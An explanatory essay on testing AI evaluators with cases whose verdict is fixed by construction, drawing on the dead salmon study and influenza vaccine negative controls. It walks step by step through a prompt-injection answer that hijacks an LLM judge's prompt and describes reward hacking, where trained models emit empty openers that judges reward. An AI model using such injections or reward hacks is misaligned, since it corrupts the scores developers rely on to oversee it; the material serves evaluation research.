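# Using logically impossible cases as sanity checks for AI evaluators

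## Evaluators, and cases whose right answer is fixed in advance

An AI evaluator is any automated tool that judges an AI system or its output. Developers rely on evaluators because AI systems write and do far more than people can review. For most of that material, nobody knows the right verdict beforehand, so an evaluator's mistakes are hard to see. One way to expose them is to give the evaluator a case whose right answer follows from how it was built, such as asking which of two identical copies of an essay is better. An *impossible case* is built so that one particular verdict cannot be correct, and an evaluator that returns that verdict has made a mistake. Because researchers have this *ground truth by construction*, they can identify the mistake without anyone labeling the case.

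The most common evaluator is the *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. Developers use judges to rank finished models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also use judges' scores as the reward in training, and to pick the best of several candidate responses once a model is in use. A *monitor* is a model or program that reads an AI agent's actions or its written reasoning and flags misconduct. A *detector* sorts material by origin, most often into human-written and machine-written text. Interpretability tools take the numbers that pass between a neural network's layers (its activations) and return a claim about what the network represents or computes.

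### Why human labels do not settle the matter

The usual way to check an evaluator is to compare its verdicts with people's, which is slow. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied language models' feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and experts needed an estimated 200 hours to label the output of five models. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare pairs of answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model.

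Human judgments remain uncertain despite the time they take. Agreement between annotators was only 66% on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, two well-known sets of human comparisons. Feng and colleagues also tested whether people agree with themselves by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. On complex tasks, the two verdicts conflicted for about a third of the pairs.

If annotators mislabel cases, a judge's apparent error rates measure how often it disagrees with the annotators rather than how often it is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works through this problem. Researchers can correct for it, but they need to know how often the annotators err and must assume that the judge and the annotators make mistakes independently.

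### Two kinds of error

Suppose an evaluator looks for some property, such as a fault in an answer. Its *sensitivity* is the share of cases with the property that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of cases without the property that it flags anyway, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. The difference matters because a single accuracy figure can hide a very poor evaluator. The 14 LLM judges that Jain and colleagues tested mostly accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, yet they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. For 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge with those round figures would produce roughly these counts:

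| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback | 19 | 56 | 75 |
| Valid feedback | 37 | 888 | 925 |

Sensitivity is 19 out of 75, or 25%, and the false-positive rate is 37 out of 925, or 4%. (Jain and colleagues treat *valid* as the positive class, so their "true positive rate" is the specificity here.) The judge is right about 907 items in 1,000, fewer than the 925 that a program would get right by accepting everything.

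Such errors also distort the scores a judge gives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that got every question wrong would still score 30% under that judge.

Constructed cases let researchers fill in the table without annotators. A *null case* lacks the property by construction, so it belongs in the lower row and any flag is an error. A *positive control* has the property by construction, so it belongs in the upper row and any miss is an error.

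### What guarantees the answer

Sometimes logic alone guarantees the answer. Two identical texts cannot differ in quality, and if answer A is better than answer B, then B is not better than A, whichever the judge reads first. A verdict that breaks either rule is wrong whatever the facts are. But the wording of the question can spoil the test. If the judge must name a winner between two identical answers, naming one is not in itself an error.

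The order of events also guarantees some answers, because a cause cannot come after its effect. For example, a chatbot released in 2022 could not have written an essay printed in 1990. This principle is about as safe as logic, but using it requires someone to establish that the date is right and that nobody has rewritten the text since.

Designing a case to have a known answer is the most flexible way to guarantee that answer, and the easiest to get wrong. A researcher can fill a network with random weights, so that it has learned nothing, or plant a fact in a model and check whether a tool finds it. The answer is then only as certain as the researcher's control over the case. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes tests in which researchers edit an answer so that the correct verdict ought to change. These tests still depend on human labels, because three people decide whether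 an edit has that effect. If two of them misread it, a judge that was right is marked wrong.

It is also easy to confuse an impossible result with an unlikely one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run reported 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, and put the model's initial accuracy at 100%. The researchers had already read transcripts in which the model gave a wrong answer, so the count of zero incorrect answers had to be wrong. They traced the error to the program that read the judge's verdicts, which searched for the word "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT".

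They advise checking a judge's output for impossible values before trusting any label. Their two examples are a count of zero for an outcome known to exist and an accuracy too high for a model of that size. Only the first is a contradiction, because a small model could in principle answer every question correctly. A perfect score is therefore a strong reason for suspicion, but not proof of an error.

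### The dead salmon

The best-known null case comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Software divides the scanned volume into small cells called voxels and tests whether the signal in each one differs between viewing the photographs and rest.

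The threshold was p < 0.001, which means a voxel with no real effect passes about once in a thousand tests. The search covered 8,064 voxels, so chance alone should produce about eight detections. The analysis returned 16, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. At the same threshold, a typical full scan of some 130,000 voxels would produce about 130 false detections.

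Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false detection in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false detections among those reported. No active voxels remained under either correction, even at much looser settings.

Statisticians already knew this, and every major software package for brain imaging included the corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted the papers published in 2008 that analysed such scans in the standard way. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 (74%) had corrected for multiple tests, and in the lowest of the five journals they examined, 60% had. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. Because the salmon was dead, brain activity could not explain its 16 voxels, which in a living volunteer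 could have passed for a discovery about empathy.

The corrected analysis passed the test, but a threshold strict enough to erase everything would have passed too. Bennett and colleagues warn of this danger. The simplest correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, discards real signal in brain data because activity in neighbouring voxels is correlated. Checking that an analysis still detects real activity requires a positive control, and a dead salmon cannot serve as one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the salmon's name to analyses that return an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

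### Vaccines outside the influenza season

The salmon was a demonstration, but in epidemiology null cases have changed how researchers read a whole body of results. For years, studies reported that older people who got the influenza vaccine were about half as likely to die in winter as those who didn't. In *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, Simonsen, Taylor and colleagues (2007) pointed out that influenza accounts for only about 5% of winter deaths. A vaccine that acts only against influenza cannot prevent ten times as many deaths as influenza causes. The contradiction is not purely logical, because the 5% is an estimate, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong to remove it.

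Another check is to look at periods when no influenza is circulating, when the vaccine should make no difference. Lisa Jackson and colleagues did this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), which followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. Vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before the influenza season, 0.56 times during it and 0.74 times after it. The apparent benefit was therefore largest before the vaccine had anything to act on. The most likely explanation is that people who are close to death tend not to get vaccinated, which epidemiologists call *healthy vaccinee bias*. The gap then narrows over the year as the frailest of the unvaccinated die. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses made the gap larger.

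Epidemiologists call this kind of check a *negative control*, and political scientists and economists use a similar check called a placebo test. *Negative controls and how to use them*, guidance by Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for a valid negative control. The exposure must have no causal link to the outcome, and the comparison must be open to the same biases as the one researchers care about. The second condition is easy to neglect. The guidance cites a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the biases should be the same.

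Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) collected the evidence on influenza vaccines in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*. They found 23 observational studies that reported an effect outside the influenza season. These studies gave 31 such estimates, all adjusted for differences between the groups. Thirteen estimates, from nine of the studies (39%), were statistically significant, while only one or two would be expected by chance. Significant effects were more common for deaths from any cause than for other outcomes.

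Hak and colleagues did not accept that these results were impossible. They argued that some influenza circulates in the months on either side of the season, and that an infection can raise the risk of death long after the illness itself. Both points are fair, but neither fits the figures well. A little influenza in the autumn might give the vaccine a small effect then, but it could hardly make the vaccine look more effective than in midwinter, and delayed deaths cannot explain an effect that appears before the season.

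Other critics held that the bias in autumn differs from the bias in winter, because people who die early have had fewer chances to get vaccinated, so autumn figures can't be used to judge winter ones. Jackson, Yu and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Further Evidence for Bias in Observational Studies of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, using data from 2009/10, when a pandemic strain had almost entirely displaced seasonal influenza in the United States. The seasonal vaccine still appeared to cut deaths. The risk among the vaccinated was 0.65 times that of the unvaccinated in autumn, 0.80 times in winter and 0.84 times in summer. The pandemic strain was circulating that autumn, which weakens the test somewhat, though it killed few older people. The off-season is not completely free of influenza, but the bias is hard to doubt after this result.

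Better methods do pass the test. Wong and colleagues, as discussed by Remschmidt and colleagues, re-analysed Canadian records using near-random variation in who gets vaccinated, and the off-season effect disappeared. *Spotlight influenza* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021), a Finnish study of about a million older people per season, used hospital visits for respiratory infection between July and September as its negative control. After adjustment, the vaccinated had between 1.00 and 1.08 times the risk of the unvaccinated, so the analysis showed no spurious protection. A few samples tested positive for influenza even in those months. Baum and colleagues also concede that a control period after the season can understate the bias, because many of the frailest people have died by then.

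### What a wrong verdict proves

A sound evaluator never returns a verdict that cannot be true, so one such verdict is enough to show that an evaluator is unsound. This inference assumes that the case is what its builder believes it to be, and critics of off-season estimates attacked that assumption. If a case is only nearly impossible, or if the evaluator openly allows for some errors, as a test with a threshold of p < 0.001 does, researchers have to compare the number of failures with the number they should expect.

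A failed check does not show where the fault is. The trivia judge may have graded every answer properly, since the error lay in the program that read its verdicts. A failure also does not make every other verdict false. Fireman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Influenza vaccination and mortality*, examined 115,823 deaths among older Californians. Outside the influenza weeks, the odds of death among the vaccinated were 0.34 times those of the unvaccinated in early November, and the ratio rose to 0.76 by August. After they allowed for this large bias, the vaccine still appeared to prevent 4.6% of deaths during the influenza season (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.3%).

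Passing a test proves much less than failing one. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) note in *Negative controls* that two opposite biases can cancel out and leave a reassuring result. This could happen in vaccine studies, because in most of those that Remschmidt and colleagues reviewed, the vaccinated had more chronic illness than the unvaccinated, which pushes the estimate the other way. The constructed case may also be too easy. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested seven LLM judges on six simple kinds of answer, including a correct answer with a true detail added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a refusal. All seven judges passed, but they still differed in how well they handled realistic answers.

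An evaluator that never flags anything passes every null case, so researchers pair null cases with positive controls. *Long-term gastrointestinal outcomes of COVID-19* used both. The positive control was fatigue, which was already known to follow COVID-19, and the researchers found that link. For a null exposure, they compared 571,291 people who received an influenza vaccine on an even-numbered day of the month with 605,453 who received one on an odd-numbered day.

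## Identical, empty and content-free answers given to LLM judges

The simplest null case for an LLM judge is comparing an answer with itself, with a tie allowed. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call the rate of false preferences on such pairs the judge's *dark current*, after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They cite an earlier check for ties on identical answers, from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench.

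They gave 120 comparisons to each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Forty comparisons used identical text, 40 used two empty answers, and 40 used two answers made only of blank space. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B called a tie every time. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in 80 comparisons, a dark current of 67%. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

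The 67% figure is a misleading measure of how often the judge invents a preference, because it depends on how many pairs of each kind the researchers included. Llama-3.1-8B made no errors on the 40 text duplicates and failed on all 80 of the empty or blank ones. With 40 text pairs and 10 blank ones, its error rate would have been 20%. The paper's revised version reports two rates, a *core* rate for ordinary text and an *edge* rate for empty and blank answers.

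The 80 failures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 40 empty comparisons used the same prompt, and so did the 40 blank ones. The count mostly shows that the judge gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated. The edge rate still matters in practice, because a model that crashes or runs out of time can return an empty answer.

### Different wording, equal quality

A judge can pass the duplicate test just by detecting that two texts match. A harder null case uses two answers that differ in wording but not in quality. Usami and colleagues built such pairs from checklists. They wrote ten tasks with five required elements each and defined an answer's quality as the number of elements it includes. By this definition, two answers with the same elements in different words are equal in quality. An answer that has all the elements of another plus one more is better,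 so the same materials also provide a positive control.

Each judge saw 60 equal pairs in both orders and could call a tie. Its two verdicts on a pair can combine in four ways:

- It picks the same answer both times, which is a stable preference for that answer's content.
- It picks the same slot both times, for example whichever answer comes first, so the winner changes with the order.
- It names a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other, which Usami and colleagues call a *one-sided commit*.
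- It calls a tie both times, which is correct.

The false-preference rate counts single verdicts. A stable preference or a slot preference makes both verdicts on a pair wrong, and a one-sided commit makes one of the two wrong. If *S*, *P* and *O* are the shares of pairs with a stable preference, a slot preference and a one-sided commit, the false-preference rate is

F = S + P + O/2.

For Qwen2.5-32B, this gives (0 + 5 + 21/2) / 60 = 15.5/60, or 25.8%. The counts for all three judges were:

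| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One-sided commit | Two ties | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same error rate but need different remedies. Developers could fix nearly all of Llama's errors by presenting each pair in both orders and treating a reversed verdict as a tie. The same rule would still leave a false winner in 27 of Qwen2.5-14B's 60 pairs.

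Whether those 27 verdicts are mistakes depends on what the judge is supposed to grade. The checklist doesn't cover style, so a consistent preference for one wording is an error here, though it might be good judgment in a writing contest.

Passing the duplicate test predicted very little about this harder one. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on every pair of identical texts and on none of the reworded pairs. Qwen2.5-14B had no dark current at all, even on blank answers, and still named a winner in 119 of 120 comparisons between equal answers. (Metamorphic tests, described later, apply rewording much more widely.)

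On the positive control, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer in 61% of comparisons when that answer had one extra element, and reached 75% only when it had four. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 94% of comparisons when it had one extra element.

### Verdicts that reverse with the order

Slot preference is common outside checklists too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models compare pairs of answers to 194 ordinary prompts, showing each pair in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. The answers weren't designed to be equal, so the right verdict is unknown, but whenever the winner changed, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

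A reversal does not have to mean slot preference. The answers might be so close that the judge wavers. Awuni and colleagues show how far this explanation can go. Suppose the judge has a real preference for one answer and, each time it reads the pair, picks that answer with probability *p*, independently of the other reading. The two verdicts disagree if it picks the answer once and fails to pick it once, which happens with probability

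R = 2p(1 − p).

The chance of a reversal is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Mixing easy and hard pairs, each with its own *p*, cannot raise it. Independent random variation in the verdicts therefore cannot produce reversals in more than half of all pairs, so Gemma's 78.8% must have another cause.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*. The winner changes whenever it picks the same slot twice, with probability

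R = q² + (1 − q)².

A *q* of about 0.88 would produce Gemma's reversal rate, and 0.63 would produce Yi's. A preference for the second slot would fit these rates equally well, but the panel as a whole chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Llama's and Qwen's rates are below 50%, so their reversals could come from wavering, a mild slot preference or both.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict reverses. This removes preferences based only on position, but it also discards any real judgment in the reversed verdicts. The study mainly measured how much extra support judges give to answers from their own model family, which averaged 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points over pairs with consistent verdicts. The larger figure gives some idea of how much of this favoritism unstable judges can obscure, but it is not a corrected estimate,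 because selecting consistent pairs also changes the mix of judges. Qwen supplied many more of those pairs than Gemma.

Awuni and colleagues left out a fifth family, Falcon 40B, partly because it called a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons. Such a judge would do well on identical answers even though it would be nearly useless for comparing different ones.

### What a stricter prompt costs

Developers can push an ordinary judge in the same direction by changing its instructions. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, telling it to call a tie if two answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, length or surface form. Its false preferences on equal pairs fell from 25.8% to zero, but its sensitivity to a difference of one element also fell, from 94% to 50%. It never chose the worse answer, so every miss was a tie. It caught all differences of five elements under both prompts.

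An earlier version of the paper concluded that the prompt changes only the judge's threshold for naming a winner, not its ability to tell answers apart. The revision withdraws that claim.

The better prompt depends on the pairs a judge will meet. Usami and colleagues describe the expected cost of a judge as a weighted sum of its errors. Leaving out unreadable verdicts, it has the form

cost = π · c_F · F + (1 − π)(c_W · W + c_T · T),

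where π is the share of pairs with no real difference, *F* is the false-preference rate on them, and *W* and *T* are the rates of wrong choices and of ties on the other pairs. The three *c* terms are the costs of each error. Take the checklist figures, assume that all real differences are of one element, and let a false preference cost as much as a missed difference. The strict prompt then avoids 0.258π of error and adds 0.44(1 − π), so it pays off only if more than about 63% of the pairs are equal in quality. A developer who compares two nearly identical versions of a model might be in that position, but someone ranking very different models probably isn't.

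Usami and colleagues then tested exact duplicates on more realistic material. They drew 102 questions, 17 from each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives each question a preferred answer and rejected ones. The judges were a Qwen2.5 model and the newer Qwen3.6. Each compared the preferred answer with itself, and then with a rejected answer of similar length in both orders. The neutral prompt called for a tie if the answers were "substantially equivalent in overall quality", while the strict one allowed a winner only for "a material quality advantage".

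Neither judge named a winner between identical answers under either prompt (0 of 102 for each combination of judge and prompt), though the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%. The second requirement, usefulness, was that the lower 95% confidence bound on the judge's rate of choosing the preferred answer be at least 0.75. Both judges fell short under the strict prompt, with lower bounds of 0.539 and 0.745. The strict prompt could not reduce errors on identical answers, since the neutral prompt already produced none.

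Some of these misses may not be judge errors. The preferred answer is better according to the benchmark's labels, not by construction, and the labels don't record whether the difference is "material". A judge that calls a tie on a small difference could be following the strict prompt correctly.

A judge can also do well on average but poorly in one area. In a later run on 485 questions, another judge met both requirements overall. But on the subset that tests precise instruction following, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons under the strict prompt.

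Newer judges mostly pass these tests. On the same 102 questions, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, twice preferred one of two identical answers under the neutral prompt. In another study, Usami and colleagues used pairs of different programs that behave identically over a limited set of inputs, so a computer can check every case. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss and Nemotron all met the requirements for calling ties on equivalent programs and for spotting faulty ones.

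Some prompts also showed a third program, known to be faulty, and told the judge to compare only the original two. With this addition, Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties on 32 equivalent pairs fell from 100% to 86% under the neutral prompt. The verdicts of gpt-oss did not change.

One run failed because the judge, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the researchers' program was set to reject. Under the neutral prompt, 22 of the 102 verdicts on identical answers were invalid. Usami and colleagues recorded them as invalid and drew no conclusion about the judge. If their program had treated unreadable verdicts as ties, as a programmer could easily have done, those 22 failures would have counted as correct.

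### Constant answers that win benchmarks

An answer without content is another null case. A model that returns the same sentence to every request should lose nearly every comparison with a model that responds to the request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such *null models* and tested them on three popular benchmarks, all of which used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

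Plain constant answers failed, as they should. On the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a model that always answered "Pick me!" won less than 1% of its comparisons, and so did constant answers containing praise for their accuracy and completeness.

Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant answer that attacks the layout of the judge's prompt. AlpacaEval's prompt places each answer between quotation marks beside a one-letter label. The crafted answer works in these steps:

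1. It closes its own quotation marks early, so that the rest of the text looks like part of the benchmark's prompt.
2. It tells the judge to ignore the answers above.
3. It supplies a fake instruction, "Output nothing", along with two fake answers, both empty.
4. The judge compares the two empty answers and picks the first, which carries the null model's label.

The last step exploits a judge's preference between two answers that contain nothing, the same weakness that the edge rate of dark current measures. AlpacaEval's prompt did not allow a tie, so GPT-4 had to pick one, and its choice was predictable because it tended to pick the first. The text also works when the benchmark reverses the order of the answers, because it then makes the judge overwrite the rival's entry instead.

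This constant answer won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length. Adding a prefix of nonsense characters, found by automated search, raised its win rate to 86.5%. The best verified entry at the time had 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Part of the AlpacaEval result came from the adjustment, which is meant to stop long answers from winning on length alone and so favored this short one. Without the adjustment, the answer with the prefix won 76.9% of comparisons.

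These results are best treated as historical. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge in its code, lists Gemini 2.5 as its official judge, and has each pair of answers judged in both orders. Swapping the order would not be a reliable defence by itself, because Zheng and colleagues designed their answer to win in either position.

A plain answer such as "Pick me!" tests whether a judge detects that an answer has no content, which GPT-4 did, while the crafted text tests whether an attacker can take over the judge's prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes another called JudgeDeceiver, in which the attacker controls one candidate answer and optimises it against invented competing answers. A judge that passes every non-adversarial null case can still be vulnerable to both attacks.

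### Trivial strings that earn a reward

Judges that supply rewards in training have failed on much simpler input. Such a judge typically sees a question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered the problem by accident when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

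They then tested ten strings that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the response to the questions in five datasets, so every acceptance was an error. They also measured how well many of the judges agreed with people on 500 real responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

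| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and dataset | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

OpenAI's o1 accepted content-free answers 6.0% of the time on average, and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, with a worst result of 57.7% for a single blank space on a set of maths problems. Agreement with human judgements barely predicts these failures. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty phrases more than four times as often. Real responses almost always contain an attempt at the problem, so a test built from them doesn't reveal this flaw.

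The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate in its family on the ten strings, but it was hardly judging at all, since its agreement with people was 0.10.

Zhao and colleagues found two remedies, the more thorough of which was retraining the judge. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually only restates the task, and labelled it as wrong. They then added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, rejected almost all of the ten strings, none of which appeared in the added data, without losing agreement with people.

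The simpler remedy was to leave the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable, and raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

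Results for more recent models are mixed. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested open-weight judges with 14 kinds of empty response on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and no other empty response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, but a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Its prompt already left out the question, so that remedy had not protected it. A developer who had tried only the ten strings from 2025 could easily have called this judge safe.

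A flaw in the judge does harm in training only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where *N* is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of responses that consist of the string, and *FPR* is the rate at which the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. If a model wrote "Thought process:" in 4.4% of its responses, its exposure under Qwen3.8-27B would be about 0.17. A lone brace at the same frequency under Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have an exposure of about 9.5. In the main experiment, no string with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

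They tested the idea by training a small model against seven judges. In each of the 12 main runs where the model began to exploit a string, the first string it exploited had the highest exposure. The string the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

More accurate judges were not necessarily safer. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. Every case of exploitation came from hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem, so a trivial string gains the most when few honest attempts succeed.

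The experiment worked only because Lyu and colleagues planted the strings. Before that, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories, and unmodified models never began to exploit a judge. The researchers therefore mixed the strings into an earlier stage of training, replacing about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Their results predict which loophole a model will use once it produces such strings, but are much weaker evidence of how often models start producing them without planting. The training collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw shows that this can happen.

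### Tables that match by construction

A null case can also contain a complete, realistic answer with no errors. In *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) describe how Reducto, a company that sells document-reading software, ran its own experiment of this kind. The task was to check whether an HTML table faithfully reproduces a table in an image.

The researchers took tables from public PDF files, converted them to HTML with Reducto's software, and rendered the HTML as a new image. The judge saw this image instead of the original. Any conversion mistake therefore appears in both the image and the HTML, so the two still match. This gave 538 matching pairs. For the positive control, the researchers made one change to the HTML of each pair, such as altering a number, swapping two letters, removing a row or putting a row in bold italics.

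Seven commercial models, all current in mid-2026, graded every pair on content, structure and formatting. This makes the results better evidence about leading commercial judges than the tests on GPT-4o and Claude 4. Billa and colleagues report that the models flagged errors in matching tables at "non-trivial rates", and that the models with fewer false alarms were not always better judges. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged errors relatively rarely but often missed the planted ones. The Gemini model caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Billa and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.8 for uses where false alarms are a serious problem. Its false-positive rate was less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

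One table contained the misprint "Primany" in both the image and the HTML. Five of the seven judges corrected the word to "Primary" when reading the image, then rejected the pair because the HTML did not match. This error would be hard to catch with human labels, since a tired annotator could easily make the same correction.

Reducto has an interest in the result, because false alarms by judges lower the measured quality of its own product, but it has published the tables and prompts so others can repeat the test. The match depends on the rendering program, which limits image size, so a judge could fairly complain that a dense table has become hard to read. Billa and colleagues recommend asking separate questions about content, structure and formatting instead of using one combined prompt. They say this considerably reduced false alarms in the company's own work, but they give no figures.

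## Dates that rule an answer out

Dates provide ready-made null cases, sometimes millions of them, whereas someone had to write or assemble every case described so far. No language model wrote a text that existed before such models came into wide use, so a detector that flags it as machine-written is wrong. A document published after a model's training ended was not in the training data, so a tool that identifies it as training data is also wrong. A model also cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training.

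These checks depend on choosing the right date. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, but people had already put some text from GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the web. A model's announced "knowledge cutoff" generally covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and later stages can add newer material, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier models need only one text*. Only text published after the model's release is certain to be absent from its training data.

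### Text from before ChatGPT

Old text can reveal large differences between detectors without anyone labeling a document. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native speakers of English, ran several detectors on papers from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. The worst detectors measure how predictable each word is, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words. Three of them flagged at least 99.8% of the papers.

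Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same idea on a much larger scale. To estimate how much of the public web contains text that AI has written or edited, they analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, made between January 2019 and August 2026. Each snapshot preserves pages as they were when captured, so the text can't include later edits.

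Visokay and colleagues counted every flag in the thirty snapshots from before January 2022 as a false positive. Their main detector was an open-weight model from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. They had set its threshold for English so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English-only pages and 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that contain English and at least one other language.

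Bilingual pages make up about a quarter of the study, so unnoticed errors on them alone would make about 7% of the web look AI-generated in a year when almost none of it was. The errors also clustered within websites, which suggests the detector was reacting to site templates rather than the writing. The benchmark revealed little of this, partly because its texts came from the same collection as the detector's training data.

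Visokay and colleagues also tested whether the flagged pages could really have been early machine-written text. They drew 670 pages at random from each of the 30 old snapshots and ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on all 20,100. It flagged two pages. The open model had flagged 1,593 pages in the same sample, but neither of those two.

This is strong evidence, although the two detectors come from the same company and tend to miss the same texts. On one benchmark of AI-written text, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the texts that the open model caught. If the 1,593 flagged pages had been machine-written, Pangram 4 should have caught about 1,500 of them, but it caught none. The main doubt is that the benchmark's texts mostly come from models from around 2023, and text from an older model such as GPT-2 might be harder or easier to recognize.

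The overlap between Pangram's flags and those of another detector, Binoculars, also suggests that few, if any, of the old pages were machine-written. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and it shares neither training data nor design with Pangram's model. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages containing English, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If 1% of those pages had been machine-written and each detector had independently caught half of them, both would have flagged about 4,400 more pages.

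Any machine-written pages in the old snapshots would inflate the measured error rate and make the final estimate too low, so the assumption is cautious. After correcting for the detectors' errors with a formula explained in a later section, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

The old snapshots can also test the corrected estimate, which should be close to zero for 2019. The 2019 estimates ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. An error of that size hardly matters beside 24%, but it would matter a lot for government and university sites, where the estimate for August 2026 is only about 6%.

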